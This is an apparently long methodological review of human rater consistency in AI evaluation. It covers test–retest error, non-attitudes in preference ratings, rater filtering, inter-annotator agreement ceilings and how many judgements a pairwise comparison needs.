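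Ju and Aral also looked for combinations of human and AI personality that worked especially well or badly. Some combinations changed the quality of the advertisements, as judged by other people, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. But no combination had a statistically significant effect on the participants' own teamwork ratings after correction for the number of tests. The largest estimates for the social side of teamwork were about 0.20 standard deviations, too small to establish even with this sample. Personality may therefore affect how well someone works with a model without much affecting how they rate it.

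Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2012), in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, asked 263 crowd workers to judge whether pages from books were relevant to a topic, and compared their labels with an existing reference set. More open and more conscientious workers were more accurate, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. Each trait accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and the worker's region was more strongly related to accuracy than either trait. Conscientious raters may make fewer mistakes, but this does not show whether they prefer longer answers or a different model. Traits also barely predict how often raters contradict themselves when they judge the same item again.

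If a trait's correlation with preference is around 0.2, a study needs about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 32 people, only a correlation above about 0.35 would reach statistical significance. Each person would also need to compare both models on the same prompts for the study to measure preference and not just high or low scores.

### Simulated personalities

Finding hundreds of people with the right mix of traits is expensive, so some researchers ask language models to play them. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by using the same design in 2,000 simulated conversations and a study of 290 real people. The simulated and real participants negotiated over a job or dealt with an AI that might hide information. In the simulated job negotiations, the simulated person's personality influenced the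 results most. Among real people, personality mattered much less than how the AI behaved, especially whether it revealed its reasoning.

This contrast may exaggerate the difference for agreeableness, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on it. But there is good reason to expect simulations to overstate personality, since a model told to be disagreeable has little else to base its behavior on, while a disagreeable person is also influenced by their job, their mood and their opinion about the question. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models produced effects two to three times as large as those in people.

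In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models judged search results while acting out different Big Five traits. Models told to be disagreeable agreed best with human labels. With one model, for example, kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308. This may help someone writing instructions for a model judge, but it isn't evidence about human raters and gives no reason to recruit disagreeable people.

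For *PACIFIC* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 artificial preferences, each written to express a high or low level of one trait. A model predicted the intended answer to a new question 63% of the time when given other preferences written for the same trait, and 29% of the time when given preferences written for different traits. This shows that a model can find a pattern the researchers built into the preferences, but it doesn't show that people's preferences follow that pattern. The researchers also asked 15 people whether they liked the intended answers, and they did 91% of the time. But each person saw only questions that matched their own strongest trait, so we don't know whether people with the opposite trait would have liked the same answers.

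*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used choices that real people in five countries had made between chatbot replies. A language model saw each person's demographic details and choice, and wrote an explanation of the choice in terms of personality traits and values. Training on these explanations improved predictions of how groups of people answer surveys. However, nobody had measured the traits of the people who made the choices, and Dey and colleagues describe the explanations as plausible accounts rather than facts about those people.

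## The same rater asked twice

If a lasting trait or taste decides which response a person prefers, that person should usually make the same choice again a few days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this by analysing the choices of 87 people, who compared answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. For each question, one model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two answers, one with access to notes about the person's habits and recent life and one without. People rated which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

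Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), while random choices would have matched about half the time. They repeated their preference in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called the response "much better" and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

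These people were unusually well placed to judge because the questions and notes were their own. The researchers also screened about 100 questions per person and kept the 15 whose answers differed most in substance. Unfamiliar subjects and near-identical answers therefore don't explain the changes.

### The error rate behind 68%

A simple model turns this agreement into an error rate. Suppose a person truly prefers one of the two responses, and each judgement picks the other one with probability *e*. The two sessions agree if both judgements are right, with probability (1 − *e*)², or if both are wrong, with probability *e*². So

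(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.68

2*e*² − 2*e* + 0.32 = 0

*e* = 0.20

(The other solution, 0.80, would mean that people usually choose the response they like less.) On this model, one judgement in five is wrong. These errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%, so a study needs more comparisons to detect the same preference.

The model assumes that the true preference stayed the same for three days. One participant's question was when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. By the second session the deadline had passed, so the participant might reasonably have wanted something different from the answer. If preferences changed, the model wrongly counts those changes as errors. It also assumes that the two judgements are independent. If people remembered their first choice and repeated it, the estimate of *e* would be too low.

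Another assumption is that *e* is the same for every pair. More likely, people find some choices easy and others impossible. At the extreme, they might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Agreement would again be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but the average error rate would be 32%, counting a random choice as a 50% error rate. Any variation in *e* between pairs raises the average above 20%. A third session would not distinguish the two accounts, because under both, people would choose the same response all three times in 52% of pairs.

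Ties, by contrast, may make the estimated error rate too high. People had chosen one response over the other in all 75 comparisons the first time, but in the second session they could also answer "about the same". The paper counts a match only when someone preferred the same response both times, and it does not report how many of the other 24 comparisons became ties. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of the 75 repeats were ties, that would be about 14, and people would have reversed their preference in 10 of the remaining 61. The error rate would then be 0.09.

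Ties can make a similar difference to agreement between two people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators who compared research ideas gave the same verdict in 44% of cases but chose opposite sides in 10%.

The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 57% to 77%, which puts *e* between 0.13 and 0.32. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten people made all 75 comparisons and some may be much more consistent than others. Allowing for ties as well, the error rate could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a third.

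Strong preferences are probably more stable than weak ones, but this sample doesn't establish that. In the model, the error rate is 0.15 for "much better" judgements and 0.29 for "slightly better" ones, but a difference in agreement this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The researchers still used only the "much better" judgements to test a model that predicts people's choices.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes that model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the test–retest figure of 73.9%. The comparison makes the model look closer to perfect than it is, because rater error can affect both judgements in a retest but only the one judgement that a prediction has to match. A predictor that always knew the true preference would match a single "much better" judgement about 85% of the time. The model reached 82.2% on answers written by Claude, which would be odd if 73.9% were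 the limit.

### When there may be no preference to measure

An error rate only makes sense if the rater has a true preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that often there isn't one. They start from work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Later survey researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid appearing ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results considerably.

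A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms while answering, based on whatever considerations stand out then. In experiments on gambling, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. People apparently focused on different features of the bets when choosing than when pricing. Similarly, a rater might prefer a short answer when thinking about time and a long one when thinking about risk.

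The distinction matters because a constructed preference still contains information. If someone chooses Response A three times out of four, Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. A non-attitude contains none, however often the developer asks. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and expect more trouble with questions about values or unfamiliar subjects.

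### Forty-four contradictory ratings

The main evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which collected data from 1,500 people who talked with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but never showed participants the number.

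Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Most of the 136 pairs are not contradictions, however. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. The rest mainly show people scoring different answers differently, as they should. A robustness check in the appendix, covering tens of thousands of pairs, has a similar problem. Scores differ by at least 15 points in about 54% to 55% of pairs, whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar. If unstable raters caused these differences, scores should be more consistent for identical prompts. The nearly constant rate makes more sense if the pool consists largely of different models' answers to the same prompt.

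When the prompt, response and model all had to be the same, 44 cases remained, and the rater's two scores differed by an average of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What it means | Example, with the two scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real opinion but answers anyway | An accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (89 and 15) | 25 |
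| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model (87 and 54) | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt (47 and 1) | 4 |
| Genuine but uncrystallised preference | The rater has a real but unsettled view | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person (63 and 85) | 1 |

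The neutral reply about Kanye West shows the reasoning behind the second category. A rater could reasonably see it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. But Ghafouri and colleagues could not think of any preference that would justify scores at opposite ends of the scale for a greeting, so they called those scores non-attitudes.

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers present this link between content and category as support for their scheme, but their sorting rules largely guaranteed it. A case counted as a non-attitude if its content seemed to give nobody a reason for a preference, and greetings were the standard example of such content. The researchers did the sorting themselves and accept that others might classify borderline cases differently. They also accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable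 constructed preference can produce the same scores.

The 44 cases also don't show how often people score inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues chose them because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical exchanges people scored consistently. Their finding that 57% of these cases were non-attitudes therefore doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings, or even of repeated ratings, lack an opinion behind them.

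Some of the cases may not come from separate occasions. PRISM's opening turn showed replies from up to four models, but every later turn showed two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies from one model can easily be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a participant thanked the model for its advice, and the reply, which mentioned tips on investing money, received scores of 100 and 50. The participant is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations and got the same reply, so both copies were probably on the screen together. The participant may have wanted to pick a winner and moved one slider down at random. The difference in scores would still be meaningless, but it would be weak evidence about whether opinions last from one day to the next.

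The three scores for the greeting must come from at least two screens, because no turn showed three replies from the same model. The other replies on each screen may have influenced the scores, since a plain greeting can look poor beside a livelier one and good beside a refusal. Kirk and colleagues also warn that a slider adds noise within a person's ratings because using one takes more thought than making a simple choice.

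### The same request in different words

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides a second dataset that lets researchers compare the same people's ratings of similar prompts. Its 100 raters each scored 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might send to a chatbot, so these are judgements of harm, not helpfulness.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help making a nuclear reactor unsafe and 0 to the other.

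One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair may not be. Its two versions received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7 from 91 people. If the wording made no difference to the raters, their individual errors should largely have cancelled out, leaving similar averages. Either most raters were reacting to superficial wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they saw a real difference that the researcher did not. This is harder to settle because Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The final set includes up to two of these versions, which would differ in harm by design.

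A pair of questions about looking for weaknesses in software gives better evidence of instability. The average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of people gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and cancelled out, as one would expect if people were unsure what to think. On a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5.0% gave scores that far apart. Nearly everyone considered those questions harmless, so their two scores had little room to differ.

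On the four pairs where one prompt should clearly have been rated more harmful, 7.9% of ratings scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request to describe cruelty to a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. That could be a non-attitude, but it could also be a slip or momentary confusion about which end of the scale meant "harmful".

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

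According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures would concern anyone who relies on such labels, but they are based on a different measure of inconsistency.

This measure compares the spread of a person's scores across all the prompts they rated on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random sets of prompts they rated. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent. But the prompts within a theme are not repeated or equivalent, and PluriHarms deliberately includes different levels of harm, so a careful rater should give a range of scores. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 90, while another gives 20 to a question about how schools record grades and 80 to a request for a pupil's personal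 details. The first rater looks more consistent, but the second may be paying closer attention.

The 13 points are the difference in average rating between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% is hard to trace. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and found that using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts.

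Some verdicts would change with any new panel, because a small shift in scores can move a borderline prompt across the threshold of 50. Li and colleagues drew 64% of their prompts from the middle three of their 11 levels of harm. The flips therefore show that majority labels from five people can easily change for borderline prompts, but not that the removed raters had no real opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics predicted a person's inconsistency. These characteristics explained almost none of it, and no coefficient was significant at the usual 5% level. One reason is that stable differences between people accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratio in their model, while differences between themes accounted for about half. A team could not have used these characteristics to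 screen out high-ratio raters. But the ratio measures spread within a theme, so the characteristics might still predict how often people reverse a judgement of the same item.

### Inattention and averaging

Inattention is a simpler explanation for contradictory ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions depend on wording and content, and persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. This rules out a dataset full of careless workers, but not brief lapses, which seem most likely in trivial exchanges. Someone can pass every check and still move a slider carelessly after reading "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

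Ratings given during a lapse of attention and ratings given without a real opinion are equally uninformative, but they have different remedies. Shorter sessions or better pay might reduce lapses, while raters with no opinion need an option such as "cannot judge". Neither dataset can show how many of the contradictions each remedy would prevent.

Another objection is that random contradictions average out over enough ratings, and that developers already have statistical models for noisy raters. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that their inconsistent raters were systematically more lenient about harm, so the errors did not cancel. They add that a single noise term would not distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters whose opinion depends on wording. The leniency result is weak support because the spread measure it relies on may depend on how harshly someone rates. If a harsh rater scores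 most prompts on a dangerous topic close to 100, those scores cannot vary much.

The second part of their reply is stronger. In a comparison of two models, truly random choices favour neither model on average. If 30% of choices are random and the better model wins 60% of the rest, its measured win rate is 57%, so it still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. But if most people construct their preferences from the same eye-catching feature, their choices are all biased in the same direction, and adding raters makes the result look more certain without removing the bias.

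Headings may be one such feature. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose between two answers, one of which was written with notes about them. The strongest predictor that they would choose that answer was whether it had more headings than the other, ahead of how relevant the notes were. Headings can make an answer easier to use, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. But a team using these choices to test whether the notes helped would partly be measuring formatting.

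### Why similarity ratings hardly moved

People can be much more consistent than any of this suggests. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two chatbot answers were. Each person saw three of the pairs again later in the session, with left and right reversed. Across the 24 repeats, they gave the same rating for overall similarity 16 times, and the average change was 0.33 points. In a second round, they rated similarity in form and meaning separately. They gave the same rating 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, with average changes of 0.25 and 0.21 points. No rating in either round changed by more than one point.

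Part of the contrast comes from how the studies count changes. One step on a five-point scale covers a quarter of its range, so a shift of 15 points on a 100-point slider would often not show up on the five-point scale. Raters in PluriHarms also look more consistent by that coarser standard, since 83.3% of ratings on equivalent prompts were within 30 points of each other. The preference study used a stricter test, counting even a one-step move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a disagreement.

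Some of the difference remains even when changes are counted in steps. A person had to move at least two steps from a "much better" judgement to break agreement, and did so in 12 of 46 cases. None of the 72 similarity repeats moved that far. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, but the two tasks differed in several ways.

| | Preference task | Similarity task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which answer would you prefer to receive? | How alike are the two answers? |
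| Guidance | No criteria for a better answer | A definition of each scale point and three worked examples |
| Time before the repeat | Three days | At least 12 other items |
| Repeats | 75, from ten people | 24 for each question, from eight people |

The time before the repeat probably matters a good deal. The similarity raters took about an hour for both rounds, so 12 items took them roughly nine minutes. Qiu and colleagues call this a substantial delay, but people can easily remember an unusual pair of answers that long, even with the sides reversed, and a rater's mood or circumstances have little time to change.

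The question raters were asked is another likely cause. A rater can judge how alike two answers are by checking whether they make the same points or use the same layout, and both answers are still on the screen the second time. Choosing which answer they would rather receive also requires raters to decide what they want, and that can change. Qiu and colleagues removed this source of variation by telling people to ignore which answer was better. They also chose pairs that ranged from fairly different to very similar, so many ratings may have been easy.

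The definitions and worked examples may have helped each person apply the scale consistently, but they did not make people agree about meaning. Ratings of meaning were the most repeatable of the three, but different people agreed on them least, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329. Agreement on form was much higher, at 0.606, probably because anyone can see whether an answer has headings or a list.

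A team that compares chatbots could likewise define "better" as more accurate or easier to act on. Raters would then probably give the same answer more often when asked twice, but the team would learn less about what the raters themselves want.

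## Trained raters who disagree about essays and research reports

Clear criteria can make one rater more consistent, but trained raters may still disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with long research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. They recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports and chose the one they preferred overall, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the request.

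On average, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Coin tosses would have produced 50% and 25%. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348), and Lv and colleagues note that claims about law are easier to verify. If chance agreement is 50%, two experts agreed on about 75% of the law pairs and 67% of the arts pairs, so they still disagreed on about a quarter of the law pairs.

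The researchers chose difficult pairs by removing reports with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning and keeping the two best for each query. Experts would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs, where one report is sometimes plainly worse. The figures resemble those from early work on RLHF. In 2022, labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the crowd workers who rated its assistant.

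### Whether agreement sets a ceiling

Lv and colleagues used the experts' choices to train a model that writes scoring criteria for each query. When a second model scored new pairs by these criteria, it scored the majority's choice higher 65.68% of the time. The researchers call the experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining errors.

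A model can match experts more often than they match each other because its choices don't have to vary as theirs do. A predictor can beat test–retest agreement for the same reason. Suppose 60% of experts prefer Report A and 40% prefer Report B. Two experts picked at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A model that always chooses A matches a random expert 60% of the time, and it matches the majority of three random experts with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%.

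How far a model could exceed 71.4% depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The table shows two extremes, and in both, the best possible predictor always picks the report that more experts prefer.

| How experts divide | Two experts agree | Best predictor matches one expert | Best predictor matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on 43% of pairs, and the rest are 50–50 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
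| Every pair divides 83–17 | 71% | 83% | 92% |

So 71.4% is a true ceiling only if every pair is either obvious to everyone or a toss-up. If raters split 83–17 on every pair, the ceiling is about 21 points higher. Three votes per pair aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth, because raters would be unanimous on 57% of pairs in either case.

The explanation for the remaining errors is also doubtful. If the new pairs had the same share of unanimous verdicts as the full set, and the model guessed on the split pairs, its overall accuracy of 65.68% means it missed 23% of the unanimous ones. If it did better than guessing on the split pairs, it missed even more. Raters sometimes agree by chance, but even if every pair were either obvious or a toss-up, chance agreement would explain only about half of these misses.

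Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two raters who followed the same rule but applied it erratically. A model trained on their labels agreed with them more (a kappa of about 0.35) than they agreed with each other (0.16). The model lost this advantage when the raters relied heavily on information it lacked.

With real raters, the advantage is smaller. For *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four people compared each of 1,752 pairs of answers. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. A model judge that could also see a human-written answer matched that majority 67.9% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agree more closely with the majority of three human coders than with the individual coders, by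 an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha.

Disagreement limits the score another expert can expect. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that if 60% of experts choose the majority answer, another expert from the same group will match it only about 60% of the time. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five had all agreed, and 63% of the time when they had split three to two.

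Split cases can also hide a model's weaknesses. The radiologists were clearly better than the models at spotting medical devices on the X-rays in unanimous cases, but the models were slightly better in split ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement. Doing the same for research reports would directly test whether ambiguity explains the model's errors.

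### Careful raters who barely agree

The research-report experts agreed well above chance. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found much less agreement about essay-like answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system. Four motivated computer science students judged answers from four models on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. They had clear guidelines, unlimited time and the chance to ask questions.

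Across four pairs of models and five qualities, Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, and 15 of the 20 values were below 0.10. (The paper appears to print them multiplied by 100.) The study was small, and kappa can be low when nearly everyone favours the same model, as the students may have favoured GPT-4o over the older GPT-3.5. This explanation is less likely for the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two strong models, where all five values were between −0.05 and 0.05.

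Raters who click at random and careful raters with unusual tastes will both disagree with other raters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that low agreement can't be used to tell the two apart, so removing raters who disagree may not be a workable way to clean up votes on open-ended questions.

A filter of this kind may remove raters with a consistent minority preference before it removes raters who choose at random. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a report that ends with a firm recommendation, and 40% always prefer one that leaves the decision to the reader. In a large pool, a rater in the majority agrees with other raters 60% of the time, a rater in the minority 40%, and a rater who chooses at random 50%. A filter that starts with the lowest agreement would discard the whole minority before the random rater.

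In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters for careless or dishonest raters, known as spammers, on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers with other checks. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people (15%) who rated harmful language in one dataset and 40 of the 207 crowd workers (19%) who answered a survey about their work in the other. Even so, the filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, the average ratings eventually drifted away from those of the genuine raters.

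On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in. Removing someone improves accuracy only if that person is a spammer, so at least half of the people each filter removed must have been genuine.

The filters mostly failed because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers varied their answers about as much as everyone else, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with others fairly often and pass the filter. In a pairwise comparison with shuffled positions, a rater who always clicks left is easier to catch, because counting left and right choices is enough.

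There are less drastic ways to look for bad raters. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each rater ranks the models overall, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better. They also recommend asking raters for written reasons. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of raters. In simulations, it could largely distinguish consistent group differences from spam, while conventional methods could make good raters look bad. It performed poorly on items that too few people from the smaller group had rated.

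Filtering also changes which items an agreement figure covers. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator had given a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. When the researchers filtered the items by what this annotator had labelled, agreement between two other annotators rose from 0.38 to 0.49, although neither had changed a label. The higher figure covers only the remaining items and does not correct the lower one.

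Developers sometimes filter preference data in a similar way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original release of HelpSteer2, a collection of helpfulness ratings, left out the samples on which raters disagreed most. A model could predict the remaining ratings well and still do badly on the questions that divide people.

### Disagreement as error or as information

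Some researchers treat disagreement as error. They think one response really is better, raters sometimes miss this, and training, clearer guidelines and majority votes help recover the truth. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, estimates each rater's reliability and infers a hidden correct label for each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues identify the belief that combining votes recovers the true signal as an assumption built into standard RLHF. This belief is reasonable because raters do overlook mistakes, some are careless, and a developer who releases a single model has to decide how it should answer.

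Other researchers treat disagreement as information about how people differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that combining votes determines which of several valid interpretations a model can learn from. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts and studies their disagreements instead of trying to remove them from the data.

In a hypothetical case, a council officer asks whether to replace a bus route with bookable minibuses. Report A recommends the change, while Report B sets out the evidence and leaves the decision open. Of 100 trained raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B.

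| | Disagreement as error | Disagreement as information |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | A is better | 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B |
| View of the 40 | They misjudged the reports | They want something else from a report |
| Next step | Clarify the guidelines and retrain the raters | Find out who prefers B, and for which requests |
| Lesson for a model | Make a recommendation | Learn when, or for whom, to make one |

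If 100 raters split 60–40 in favor of A, "A is better" is easier to act on than the split, but a panel of three such raters would choose B 35% of the time. Reporting the split preserves more information, including the raters' mistakes. If 10 of the 40 chose B only because they overlooked an error in it, correcting them would change the split to 70–30. The other 30 could be instructed to reward a clear recommendation, but the result would then partly reflect the new guidelines.

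A 60–40 split in favor of A could come from two groups of raters with stable preferences or from raters who each choose A 60% of the time. Repeating the test would help distinguish these cases, because raters with stable preferences would nearly always make the same choice again, while the others would do so only 52% of the time.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from taste. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in another, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. In the samples of these pairs that they read closely, differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of disagreements, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

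The researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, so a rater who chose the shorter response because they hadn't read the longer one would count as preferring brevity. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

Zhang and colleagues also examined reward models, which predict human preferences and guide the training of chatbots. Models trained on majority votes scored one response above the other by about as wide a margin when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this. Predicting a range of scores for each response, instead of a single score, made it easier to identify the pairs of responses that divided people.

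Researchers can also model each rater separately. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters made 4,200 judgements and explained their reasoning afterwards. Language models then predicted each rater's choices from a few of that rater's earlier choices and explanations. Accuracy was up to 9.9 percentage points higher than for a model without these examples.

Random errors would not be predictable in this way, so a consensus label discards some real differences between people. These differences may not all be matters of taste. Some raters chose "neutral" more often than others, and those who did so when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, so part of the gain may come from learning how readily a person calls a tie. People who often departed from the consensus were harder to predict, perhaps because their tastes were unusual or because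 they were less consistent.

Kraus and Kroll reject keeping every answer, because even subjective tasks produce some mistakes. They recommend running a small pilot and reading the disagreements. A team can then fix those caused by unclear instructions and keep those that come from personal judgement.

An average rating can also be useful when individual raters agree little. In a case study by Kraus and Kroll, 80 people judged whether questions to a chatbot called for a subjective answer, with about 16 people judging each question. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21. If one person's answer has a reliability of 0.21, the average of 16 has a reliability of about 0.81. An average this reliable can guide a decision for the whole group, though it is a poor predictor of what any one person would prefer.

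### What makes raters agree

Some raters agree almost perfectly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between each pair of raters' scores averaged 0.967 and never fell below 0.939.

Clear differences in quality probably explain much of this. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and half of them were about 77 characters or shorter. A rater can quickly tell whether a one-line answer to a sum is right.

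A wide range of quality also raises the correlation between raters, just as it raises an intraclass correlation. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 25 points and each rater's error has a standard deviation of 4.6, two raters' scores correlate at 25² / (25² + 4.6²) = 0.97. If the standard deviation of quality were only 5 points, the correlation would be 5² / (5² + 4.6²) = 0.54. Comparing the two best research reports on a query is closer to the second case.

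Quality gaps are unlikely to fully explain the agreement, because the nine raters also gave scores at almost the same level. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when some raters are harsher than others, was 0.996 for their average score. People who had never discussed a 100-point scale would usually differ in severity, so some shared training or criteria seem likely. However, Tiwari does not describe who the raters were or how they prepared, and it is unclear whether they saw the detailed rubric that the study's model judges used.

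*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that narrow criteria help, because the same people answered both broad and narrow questions. Seven raters agreed 62.1% of the time on which response was better overall, and 92.3% of the time on which had more of a single quality, such as detail. The raters apparently saw the same differences but weighted them differently, as one would expect if disagreement reflects what people value.

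There were only 23 cases, and the researchers chose 21 of them because models disagreed about the winner, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Model judges showed a smaller gap across 50,013 pairs, agreeing 74.0% of the time overall and 88.2% on single qualities.

The four students who judged essay-like answers also considered one quality at a time, yet they barely agreed. The difference may come from the kind of quality being judged, since deciding which answer is better reasoned requires a standard of good reasoning, whereas saying which is more detailed is mostly a description of the text. Some narrow questions are also hard to answer correctly. When two of the model judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

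These differences between tasks remain even when all raters pass the same screening test. To qualify, the 16 raters in the study by Lyu and colleagues each had to get at least nine of ten easy comparisons right. One rater's choice matched the majority of the other three 74.3% of the time on reasoning about numerical data, but only 59.5% of the time on open questions. Easy comparisons can show that raters are paying attention, but they don't give raters a shared idea of what makes one good answer better than another.

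## How many judgements a pairwise comparison needs

Individual raters disagree, but enough judgements together can show which of two models people prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, worked out how many are needed and applied the answer to two public collections of human votes. One is from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, and the other is from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare models' answers to a fixed set of prompts.

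### From a margin to a number

The number of judgements needed depends mainly on the preference margin, δ. If raters have no overall preference, each decisive judgement is like a coin toss, and the win rate from *n* independent judgements has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. A win rate is significant at the usual 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

Now suppose that raters do prefer one model, with a true win rate of 50% + δ. Measured win rates scatter around the true one, and about 90% of them lie above a point 1.28 standard errors below it. If that point is also the threshold for significance, the study has a 90% chance of detecting the preference. Statisticians call this chance the study's power. The margin then equals the two distances added together,

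δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√*n*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

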